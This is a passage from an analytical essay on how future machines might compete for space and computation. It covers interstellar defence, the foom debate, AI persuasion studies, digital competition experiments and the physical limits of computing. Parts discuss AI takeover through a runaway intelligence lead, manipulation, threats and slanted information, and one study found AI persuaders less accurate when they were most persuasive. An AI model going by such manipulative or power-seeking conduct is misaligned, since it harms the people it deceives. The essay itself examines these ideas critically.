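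The anonymous online critique *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that the laser beam would spread far too much. For infrared light with a wavelength of a micrometre, a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 60 million kilometres across in the next galaxy. To shrink the spot to 200 kilometres, the attacker would need an array as wide as the Earth's orbit, with all its parts in step to within a fraction of a wavelength. At 10 light-years, a mirror about 1,200 kilometres wide could make a spot that small. The objection supports Millidge's conclusion about galaxies because it weakens the attacker's best weapon, but the spreading would protect neighbouring stars much less.

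Dispersal also slows communication. A signal crosses a computer the size of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, but takes an hour to pass between habitats a light-hour apart. Packing matter together lets a mind think faster but makes it easier to hit. Machines that feared attack would have to accept a slower and more scattered cyberspace than the one Moravec described.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a 2026 space-governance essay, estimates that the defender in a war between stars has an advantage of about five to one, and possibly as high as twenty to one. At five to one, a defender could use a fifth of its star's power to hold off an attacker using all the power of a similar star. The defender could surround its system with debris, which would absorb the first strikes and give warning of later ones. It could also repair damage with fewer resources than the attacker needed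 to inflict it. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to wait a century after each strike to see whether it had worked. Even a completely successful attack might achieve little if the defender had ships outside the system, ready to return and rebuild from the wreckage. The ratio is the author's opinion, not the result of a model, but the reasons for it are good.

According to the same essay, attackers would probably have the advantage when two groups reach a system within a few years of each other, before either has built defences, and this stage might last 20 years. This gives settlers another reason to hurry, and it means that the first group to arrive would not always keep the system.

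### Sharing a star

Neighbours around the same star can ruin each other without weapons. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that one group can shade another's solar collectors by building its own closer to the star. A full shell of collectors at a tenth of the distance needs a hundredth of the area, so the inner group can take all the light with far less material. The outer group's best reply is to build closer still. This race stops when the collectors can no longer get rid of their heat. A black sheet at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the sun would already reach about 770 °C.

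The group that starts first has a further advantage, because collectors supply the power to build more collectors. In the essay's example, the leader has about five times as much energy as its rival after some 36 years, and could use it to destroy the rival. So the case for easy defence is weakest within a single solar system, where Moravec placed his Exes, and a machine that falls behind there could well lose everything. Hanson's fortresses are much more plausible between stars, because each group has its own source of power.

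Today's space powers are even closer together. A signal crosses Earth orbit in a fraction of a second, and satellites follow predictable paths. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict there favours whoever seizes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. He thinks deterrence and arms control could still keep the peace. His conclusion is compatible with Millidge's because the distances they consider differ by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

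### Weapons that destroy without capturing

Hanson argued that defence would be strong, except that long-range weapons might need few resources to destroy an oasis, though they would not deliver the oasis's own resources to the attacker. An attacker that wants those resources has little use for such a weapon against an oasis 10 light-years away, because survivors or closer neighbours would reach the rubble first, but it could collect the rubble if both orbited the same star.

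Machines might strike first out of fear, despite the risk of retaliation. The essay *Colder Wars* argues that this risk will not keep the peace in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. It compares this reasoning to early Cold War calls for the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had built up a nuclear arsenal. But a first strike makes the attacker safe only if the victim cannot retaliate, and an attacker 10 light-years away would wait 20 years to find out. Scattered and hidden machines would probably survive to retaliate, provided they could tell where the attack came from. The essay's conclusion is more convincing for civilizations that still depend on a few fixed sites.

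Destructive weapons could also let machines encroach on their neighbours by threat again. A machine that cannot capture its neighbour's system might threaten to destroy it unless the neighbour hands over a share of its output. The neighbour could refuse, since the attacker would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. But a machine with a long record of carrying out its threats would be hard to ignore, so reputation can reward following through on threats as well as decency.

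### If one neighbour keeps improving

A five-to-one advantage protects a defender only while the two sides stay roughly equal in strength. If one machine's strength grows 10 percent a year faster than its neighbour's, it will be five times as strong after 17 years and about twenty times as strong after 31. Hanson rules out such gaps by assuming that all machines share the same unchanging technology. Moravec expects machines to keep improving, with each gain in mental power speeding up the next. Trading designs would narrow the gap, but a machine might keep its best designs to itself.

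Both could be right at different times. In a newly settled region, machines that improve quickly might first absorb their neighbours, and the survivors might then settle into a lasting division of the region once none of them can improve much further. The winners' habits would then last, and the winners might not be the first settlers.

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark considers what happens when two expanding civilizations meet. He expects both to have reached the limits that physics sets on technology, so neither could easily conquer the other. They might not want to, because two civilizations with similar goals would both gain from sharing information, which the giver keeps. If they were open to argument, the more persuasive one could win the other over. Its goals would then spread through the other's territory at the speed of light, faster than settlers could travel.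 Tegmark grants that some civilizations might have goals that no argument could change.

Most of the limits on long-range war don't apply to persuasion. A message needs no fuel to brake, and it doesn't have to hit a moving target if the target is listening. Hanson's fortress could hold off every seed and still be converted by a message. Moravec's account suggests a defence, since a machine with a "deliberately unquestioned" constitution would be hard to convert. A machine could also refuse to run any program it received, or stop listening, though it would then miss the inventions its neighbours were trading.

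## Whether the more intelligent machine wins its neighbour's space

A machine that listens to its neighbours is at greater risk if they are more intelligent than it is. Moravec expected the more powerful mind to win almost every contest between neighbours, by understanding matter or modelling minds better.

A machine that knows better how to compute with matter can offer its neighbour an attractive merger as well as make a credible threat. Suppose one machine gets three units of computing from each kilogram and its neighbour gets one. If each holds 100 kilograms, rebuilding the neighbour's matter to the better design would raise their combined computing from 400 units to 600. They could split the extra 200 units so that both gained. But the neighbour might do better still by learning the design and rebuilding its own matter, so the offer is most attractive while the design stays secret.

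Better models of minds make gifts of slanted information more effective. Unlike a missile, however, such a gift works only if the neighbour accepts it.

### How a small lead could grow

Moravec expected gains in mental power to lead to further gains. Combined with encroachment, this creates a feedback loop in which more space gives a machine more computing power, which makes it better at encroaching and so wins it more space.

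He didn't put the loop into mathematics, but a simple model shows what it requires. Two machines divide a region, and each has computing in proportion to its matter. In every round they contest a tenth of the region, to which each contributes a tenth of its holding. If the leader holds a share s of the region, it wins this fraction of the contested part:

s^r / (s^r + (1 − s)^r)

The exponent r measures how much a machine's computing helps it encroach. Doubling the computing makes the machine twice as effective if r is 1 and four times as effective if r is 2.

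Suppose the leader starts with 55 percent. With r at 2, it passes 90 percent after 32 rounds. With r at 1, it wins back exactly what it put in and stays at 55 percent. With r at 0.5, it loses half its lead in about 14 rounds, and the two machines drift towards equality. The loop therefore works only if the returns to intelligence are more than proportional.

A leader can also grow through better methods, but only while its rival lacks them. If r is 1 and the machines start level, a machine whose methods make it 50 percent more effective reaches 60 percent of the region after ten rounds. If its rival then copies the methods, the leader keeps its 60 percent but stops growing.

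The leader must also gain more from conquest than it loses in the fighting. Even when r is 2, it gains only half a percent of the region in the first round. If the fight destroyed more than that on its side, it would be worse off than at peace, although it might accept early losses for later gains.

### The case for a runaway lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that a superior mind could have in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on them, lists these as improving one's own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine would not need to start with all six, since one that excelled at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

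Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A machine that far ahead would almost certainly win, so the dispute is about whether any machine could get that far ahead. Bostrom was thinking of a new AI among humans, but an Ex's neighbours are other Exes, and it would need to substantially exceed their combined abilities.

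In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how such a gap might open. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", known as *foom*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his explanation that "fast" meant weeks or hours. One AI would become far smarter than anything else and would soon produce technology that would take people decades. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he expected a sudden jump once an AI understood AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then improve the process that had made it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identified the central issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. If those returns stay high, a small lead in methods can become a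 large one before anyone copies it.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubted that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously powerful. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He wrote that a supercomputer might be to a person what a person is to a mouse, but it might also be what an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants do not rule mice despite having far larger brains. He also argued that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do all the same things if it runs for longer.

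*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, replies that the gap between elephants and mice is the wrong comparison, because hardware at least a million times faster than the brain is physically possible. At that speed, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI has the better argument on this point, because a defence that takes ten years to design is useless against an attack that comes next week.

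But the millionfold gap is between machines and brains, and Moravec's competitors are all machines. A machine's lead in speed over a neighbour with similar hardware would be much smaller. MIRI also concedes that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, the time and resources needed to build it may matter more than the speed of thought. Thinking faster also doesn't make messages travel faster. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have time for 20 million years of human thought while it waited for a reply from 10 light-years away. Moravec himself wrote that distant correspondents would seem even more distant as minds sped up.

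### Leaks, rivals and limits

Hanson disputed the "local" part of Yudkowsky's prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that organisms and industries progress through lots of little things and that intelligence probably does too. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he writes that a typical innovation is tiny next to the world economy. A small team would need one exceptionally big innovation in AI software to overtake everyone, according to a passage from his book *The Age of Em* reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The team would also have to keep the innovation to itself, but Hanson expects innovations to leak as rivals buy them, copy them or find them independently.

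Human history can support either side. Bostrom credits humanity's dominance to slightly better mental faculties, which let people pass on culture. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggests that better ways of storing and sharing information, rather than general intelligence, might explain this success. If so, the human example favours a well-connected group of neighbours over a more intelligent machine working alone. Another participant points out that Stone Age people, with little accumulated knowledge, had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

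Moravec had also given a reason to doubt that a single large mind would discover the most. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned his claim that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, and Moravec replied there with a small model. If the field dismissed all but ten of its 1,000 researchers and gave the remaining ten supercomputers, they would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 14 instead of year 20. He thought they would probably still fail, because ten people cannot do enough trial and error. He wrote that many contributions come from luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". By the same reasoning, a hundred independent neighbours that traded their discoveries could keep up with a single larger machine.

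The large machine could run a hundred research teams inside itself, but it would have to coordinate them. In a passage quoted in the discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, Hanson expects a vastly more powerful system to face "enormous internal coordination problems". This is plausible for anything organized like a big company, but less clear for copies of one mind, which would at least start with the same goals.

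Weaker machines can also combine. Suppose r is 2, one machine holds 40 percent of a region and two others hold 30 percent each. If all three compete separately, the leader wins 47 percent of the contested part and grows. If the other two pool their computing, they win 69 percent between them and the leader shrinks. A coalition also benefits from the steep returns that drive Moravec's loop, so a leader is safe from its neighbours only if it holds more than all of them together or can keep them apart. Better models of minds would help it keep them apart, since it could offer one neighbour a good deal for betraying the other.

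Discoveries may also run out. *Why AI May Not Foom*, an online essay, points out that a program already running at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. If every machine in a region is at least that efficient, the best can be at most four times as efficient as the worst. A fourfold advantage would still be dangerous in a contest between otherwise equal machines, but it could not keep growing. If r stayed above 1, the loop would continue even with mature technology, because a larger share of the matter would be enough to sustain it.

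### Evidence from persuasion

Researchers have measured how well machines persuade people, which bears on Moravec's slanted gifts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average.

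Training a model with ten times the computing added about 1.6 points on the opinion scale, or roughly 17 percent of the average effect. For persuasion alone to produce a runaway lead, ten times the computing would have to make a machine more than ten times as persuasive. The comparison is loose, because training is only one use of computing and an opinion scale has a ceiling. Still, the measured gain is far enough below that threshold to count against a runaway lead, at least when machines are persuading people.

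The advantage was also easy to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change a listener's mind, then used it to choose among a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Giving the models details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Facts, or statements that looked like facts, helped much more. Models told to provide information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Most of the persuasive effect in these experiments came from a large supply of relevant claims, whereas Moravec expected it to come from a deep model of the victim's mind.

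The claims were less accurate when the persuasion worked best. Overall, 81 percent were accurate, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up had no more effect than one told to inform. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

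*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still shifted opinion 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

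This result supports MIRI's view of speed, because a persuader that could say more in the time available won the argument. It also suggests that a listener could remove most of a fast talker's advantage by limiting how much it takes in at once. A neighbour as fast as the persuader would not face the same flood of claims.

People were poor at detecting false claims, and whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost nothing to do with the share of its claims that were false. A machine could do better by checking each claim as it arrived. In the 2025 experiments, a language model with web search rated claims much as professional fact-checkers did, with a correlation of 0.84. However, the model could check public facts, while an Ex might receive information that only the giver could verify.

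The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked the participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less in Moravec's setting, because a neighbour could repeat its message for centuries, but agreeing with a political statement is a far smaller concession than giving up one's territory.

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had taken paid surveys and agreed to talk. The researchers list barriers outside the laboratory, such as limited attention and login systems that keep an AI from reaching people. Machines could refuse contact too, and Moravec expected some boundaries in cyberspace to last because of distance, incompatible ways of thought and "deliberate choice". Those who lose too often can also refuse to keep competing. When participants in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion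 imagined an AI that traded shares until it owned much of the world, one objected that people would close the stock markets first.

### Programs that compete for space

Artificial life experiments come closer to Moravec's surround because their programs compete directly for territory or memory. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra as one of the first systems of this kind and notes that parasites emerged in it. These parasites were shorter than their hosts because they had lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instead. They prospered by being simpler than the programs around them, which runs against Moravec's rule, although none of these programs had anything like a mind.

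In *Petri Dish NCA* (Zhang, Risi and Darlow, 2025), neural networks compete for territory and keep adjusting themselves as they compete to gain more of it. The company Sakana AI ran up to 15 small networks on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each network proposes changes to the cells in and next to its territory, along with a list of numbers for attack and another for defence. Where networks compete for a cell, the program compares each one's attack with the others' defence and divides control of the cell accordingly.

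No network simply took over in the runs that Zhang and colleagues show. Networks gained and lost territory repeatedly, and some rose and fell in pairs, which the researchers read as a sign of cooperation. All the networks had the same architecture, so the experiment could not test whether a larger network wins. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA* project page suggests that the winners store more information on the grid, but the team was still looking for a way to measure this. Gaining territory gives a network more cells to store information in but doesn't make the network itself larger, so only part of Moravec's loop is present.

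*Digital Ecosystems* (Darlow, 2026), a follow-up with five networks, shows that the outcome depends heavily on the learning method. With the plainest method, all five networks settled into stable territories, and starting conditions influenced which one did best more than learning speed did. With a method that adapts its own step size, one network briefly captured about 75 percent of the grid and then collapsed. Darlow had added rules that help the weakest networks and replant any that nearly die out, so the survival of all five is only weak evidence that weak networks would survive without help.

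Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others by overwriting their instructions. A language model wrote new warriors and modified old ones, and the researchers kept those that fought best. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96 percent of these opponents, but the average warrior beat or tied only 28 percent because most were specialised to defeat one particular opponent.

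The researchers then evolved warriors in rounds, where each new champion had to face earlier champions. Across 96 runs, the warriors became better at fighting opponents they had never met, and one of them beat 80 percent of the human-written programs. Some warriors formed cycles, in which one beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Training against ten previous champions instead of only the latest reduced these cycles by 77 percent. Where cycles exist, no ranking from weak to strong can predict every winner, and "the more powerful mind" loses its meaning. The reduction in cycles suggests that training against varied opponents can produce something closer to general strength.

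In early tests, larger language models did not evolve significantly better Core War warriors than GPT-4.1 mini, the small model the researchers used. Repeated attempts mattered far more than model size, since a warrior that the small model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 percent of its human-written opponents on average. The early tests of larger models are weak evidence, and Core War is unfamiliar to language models.

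Core War also doesn't model how gaining space could increase computing power. The game executes one instruction for each warrior in turn, regardless of how much memory the warrior has overrun, so taking more memory never makes a warrior faster. The most successful warriors touched little of the memory and ran many threads at once, so an enemy had to stop every thread to kill them.

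## How much computation matter could hold

Unlike a Core War program, a surrounded machine can turn any matter it holds into more computing. Moravec told Blair that inert matter in such a machine is "better used for computation than for labor". Suppose two 100-kilogram machines each devote 20 kilograms to processors. If one rebuilds 60 kilograms of its limbs, sensors and stock into processors, it has four times the computing of its neighbour. If thinking decides the contests between them, the neighbour has to convert its own matter to keep up.

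The end product is *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Not all matter can become computronium, because a computer also needs power, cooling, wiring, repair and perhaps a way to avoid laser attacks. Moravec thought a sufficiently intelligent cyberspace would need almost no physical action, but it would still have to get rid of its heat.

### Counting bits

Moravec took his largest estimates from a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived. A region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable quantum states, so it can hold only a finite amount of information:

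bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) ≈ 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R

R is the region's radius in metres, E its energy, M the corresponding mass in kilograms, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Moravec's figures agree with the formula.

| Object | Mass (kg) | Radius (m) | Limit (bits) | Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 1.7 × 10^-27 | 5.3 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^6 | 10^6 |
| Human body | 70 | 1 | 2 × 10^45 | 10^45 |
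| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^6 | 10^75 | 10^75 |
| Solar system to Neptune | 2.0 × 10^30 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^86 | 10^86 |

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of very large computers, Sandberg (1999) calculates a limit of only 3.8 × 10^83 bits for the solar system because he uses a sphere about ten times as wide as the sun. The limit rises with the sphere's radius even if the extra space is empty, which suggests that it is far above what ordinary objects can hold.

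Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives a tighter estimate for one kilogram in one litre. If all the mass became radiation, it could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, whereas Bekenstein's formula allows 1.6 × 10^42. At Lloyd's density, a human body could hold about 10^33 bits, a trillionth of Moravec's figure. Even that density would require a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

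A storage limit counts the states that matter could be in, but it doesn't provide a way to put matter into a chosen state, keep it there or read it back. Moravec suggests converting an atom's mass into many low-energy photons, each storing one bit. Photons with even less energy would allow more bits, but they have longer wavelengths, so they would take up more space and tolerate less heat. Access would be slow even at ordinary densities. A computer with 10^23 bits that read a trillion of them a second would take more than 3,000 years to read its whole memory once.

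Moravec had made a much lower estimate in 1992 of one bit for every 100 atoms. He put a human brain at 10^15 bits and allowed a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings, so a city of a million people would need 10^24 bits. He counted 10^56 atoms in the solar system, enough for 10^30 such cities.

The density is cautious, since DNA stores a bit in about 32 atoms. The number of atoms is more doubtful, because nearly all of them are in the sun, mostly as hydrogen and helium. Sandberg estimates the mass of the rest of the solar system, excluding those two elements, at 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms. That is roughly 5 × 10^51 atoms, or enough for 5 × 10^25 cities. Moravec's comparison still holds, because this is far more than his figure of 10^22 stars in the visible universe.

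### What it takes to erase a bit

Running all those cities would be harder than storing them. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The lost uncertainty has to reappear elsewhere as entropy, usually in the random motion of molecules. At temperature T, each erasure releases at least

kT ln 2

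of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so its whole output could power about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

At that rate, resetting every bit in Moravec's modest solar system once would take three months, and resetting the 10^86 bits of his larger figure would take about 2 × 10^31 years. The 10^30 cities would have 10^36 inhabitants. If each brain needed ten trillion operations a second, as Moravec estimated, and each operation erased a single bit, sunlight could power only about one inhabitant in 75 at a time, so power would run short long before memory did.

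### Speed and reversible computing

Energy also limits speed. According to Lloyd, a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. One kilogram converted entirely to usable energy could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limit is a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing.

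Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach his limits, in large part because of heat. To expel its errors as heat, his one-kilogram computer would need about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun produces.

Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations a second per kilogram. If every operation erased a bit at 300 kelvin, 13,000 tonnes of such matter would use all the sun's light. A small asteroid would supply that much matter, so the only reason to convert the planets would be to store data.

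*Reversible computing* could let the remaining matter be used for computation. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without such operations. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state. This takes more memory and more steps, and some erasure is still needed. Correcting an error destroys information because several faulty states become one correct state. Clearing memory to record unpredictable outside events also destroys information.

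Reversible machines also produce less heat when they run slowly. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg takes their power use to fall with the square of their speed. For a solid ball that cools only from its surface, the largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴ / P

where P is the heat produced per cubic metre, T the highest temperature the ball can stand and σ the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. With one proposed kind of circuit, at a temperature near the melting point of the toughest materials, the radius is 470 metres. At 3 percent of full speed the same circuits produce a thousandth of the heat, so the ball can be 470 kilometres in radius. It then does about 30 million times as much computing in total.

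By the same rule, a surrounded machine can compute more by converting its limbs into computing hardware. On a fixed power supply, 100 times as much hardware can run at a tenth of the speed and do ten times as much computing in total. Idle matter is therefore worth converting even when energy is scarce, but each further kilogram adds less.

### Shells around a star

The computer engineer Robert Bradbury proposed a design for using a whole star, which he named the *Matrioshka brain*, after the Russian nesting dolls, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999). An inner shell of computronium runs on starlight, and each shell outside it runs on the waste heat of the one within. Cooler shells would use different materials and compute more slowly. Bradbury expected the layers to use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 percent for a single shell.

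*Reversible computing & MBrains* describes the outermost layer as radiating at close to the temperature of the cosmic background, the faint glow left over from the early universe. It also notes that neighbouring brains would pollute one another with heat, which is a drawback where every star has one.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds little or no advantage in nesting. If L is the star's output, T* the temperature of its surface and T that of the shell, an ideal shell can perform

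(4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

erasures a second. At 300 kelvin around the sun this is about 1.7 × 10^47, slightly above the simpler estimate, because radiation carries away more entropy than the simple rule allows. The last factor is the share of the light that the shell can put to work, about 95 percent in this case.

Computing adds entropy to the energy as it flows outward. The total added equals the entropy leaving the outermost shell minus the entropy arriving from the star, however many shells lie in between. An inner shell would only take over work that the outer one could do alone. Bradbury finds a gain from extra shells because he assumes that a single shell wastes most of the light, so layers might still help builders with inefficient collectors.

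Larger shells are cooler and can erase more bits with the same energy, but they need far more material. Cooling a shell from 1,500 kelvin to 300 takes 625 times the area and yields about 6.4 times the computing. Wright concludes that builders with limited mass should make small, hot shells. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) had also found strongly diminishing returns to size, although the best shell size is larger for computing than for other kinds of work.

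Sandberg calculates that the best temperature for erasing bits, ignoring the amount of material needed, is about 6 kelvin. At that temperature, the shell would be so large that light would take 52 days to cross it. All the solar system's matter apart from the sun, hydrogen and helium would cover it with 0.03 grams per square metre.

No arrangement of shells can hide a star's energy. Wright points out that a structure that stored the star's output would soon break apart, so it must radiate as much power as it receives. A star wrapped in computers would therefore shine as brightly as before, but in infrared, and astronomers search for such heat. *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) reports a proposal by Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams for a computer consisting of layers in the dust that an ageing star sheds. It would be about the size of the solar system and glow at around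 100 kelvin.

### Distance inside a large mind

The communication delays between fast-thinking neighbours also arise inside a single large computer. In a swarm of computers at the Earth's distance from the sun, a message between distant parts takes about 11 minutes on average. To a mind running a million times faster than a person's, that would feel like 21 years.

Sandberg measures this with the ratio

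S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

which is the number of steps a part completes while it waits for a signal from across the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, with signals at 100 metres a second and steps of a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. A computer the size of the Earth could match that only by taking about 25 steps a second.

Sandberg sketched two designs that illustrate the drawback of size. "Zeus" is a ball of diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, close to the largest it could be without being crushed by its own weight. Its processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the wiring between them fills nearly all the rest. At 4 kelvin it can erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. "Uranos" is a swarm around a sunlike star that can erase on the order of 10^46 bits a second, tens of trillions of times as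 many. But its S is also larger, at about 7 × 10^14 compared with 4 × 10^10 for Zeus.

A third design, a 100-kilometre ball of quark matter called "Chronos", looks impossible. Sandberg gives it so much mass that a black hole of equal mass would be over 7,000 times as wide, and no amount of spin could stop the ball from collapsing.

A large mind may still be possible when S is high. Sandberg points out that in the human brain, local circuits handle quick reactions while slower parts supervise them. A star-sized mind could work the same way, with fast local minds managing their own affairs and a slow central mind setting general policy. However, it would resemble a federation more than a person, and a compact rival could complete a long chain of reasoning before the large mind's parts had exchanged two messages.

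### Waiting for a colder universe

A machine that aims to maximize the total computing it ever does, however long that takes, might have a reason to postpone nearly all of it. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, falls with temperature. The cosmic background is now at about 3 kelvin, and the expansion of the universe will cool it to around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits. They conclude that a civilization with this goal should expand, secure its matter and go dormant, a strategy known as *aestivation*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. They proposed it partly to explain why nobody has seen aliens.

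The full gain is out of reach in practice. At the lowest temperature, a machine the size of a supercluster would need 10^17 years to radiate away the heat of one erasure. Sandberg and colleagues treat 10^-8 kelvin as more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain would then be a factor of nearly 300 million.

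The hypothesis also assumes a civilization that has solved its coordination problems and can hold its territory while it sleeps. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic guards. Relying on such guards while asleep would be dangerous among Moravec's competing machines, since a neighbour that stayed awake could keep improving its weapons and arguments.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic argument itself. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit depends on the background temperature only if the computer dumps its entropy into the background. It could instead put the entropy into any matter not yet in equilibrium. For example, two blocks of rock could start at 400 and 300 kelvin, each needing 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running on the heat flow between them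 could erase about 2 × 10^24 bits while both blocks settled at 350 kelvin. No energy would leave the blocks, and the temperature of space would not matter.

The universe is full of such differences, and using them now doesn't reduce what a civilization can do later. By this argument, waiting helps only when a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to equilibrium. Even before that point, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box. As space outside kept cooling, the box would become another store for entropy. Bennett and colleagues therefore see an extra incentive to take as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless.

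They are right about waiting, but only if the machines have nearly perfect insulation and reversible engines. Their model also leaves out some features of an expanding universe. A shell that radiates its heat into space at 300 kelvin wastes most of the computation it could have done, whichever side is right.

### Inward or outward

Physics gives good support to the idea that idle matter could be turned into computers holding about one bit per atom, but almost none to Moravec's larger figures, which would need states of matter that nobody knows how to control.

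Growth by refinement also has a limit. Lloyd put the memory of a laptop of his day at 10^10 bits, and a kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 nuclei, so reaching one bit per nucleus would take about 50 doublings. At the historical pace of one doubling every two years, that would take a century, during which even a front moving at the speed of light would advance only 100 light-years. Slower and more careful use of energy could extend the gains, but another star would add both power and matter, doubling the total at once.

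Adding another star does little to speed up any one mind, because signals from even the nearest one take more than four years to arrive. A machine should therefore stay compact if it needs to out-think its neighbours this year, but keep taking territory if its goal is to do the most computing over billions of years.

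## Whether rules, a single ruler or other goals could prevent the race

The choice between staying compact and taking territory matters only if machines are free to make it and want what territory offers. Hanson's model of an uncoordinated front assumes many independent competitors, at least some of which want to expand. A strong enough authority might stop them from acting independently, and competitors with different goals might not want to expand.

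### While the centre can still catch up

Hanson argues in his 2008 chapter that the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era", which starts when competing settlers can first leave for other stars. While the home system is growing or innovating quickly, defectors gain little by leaving early, because richer and more advanced forces can follow and overrun them. Such reprisals become steadily harder once growth at home slows.

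If defectors spread at speed v, and pursuers leave T years later at a faster speed w, the pursuers catch up after

T × w / (w − v)

years. Suppose the defectors' front advances at a quarter of the speed of light and the pursuers leave a century later. With ships that average 0.99c, the pursuers catch up in year 134, when the defectors could have reached about 350 star systems. At 0.30c they need 600 years, and the defectors could have reached more than 30,000 systems. If both sides move at the same speed, the pursuers never catch up.

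The pursuers must also win when they arrive. If their industry at home doubled every ten years, it would grow a thousandfold in that century, enough to overcome even a strong advantage for defenders. An industry that had stopped growing would not give them this added strength.

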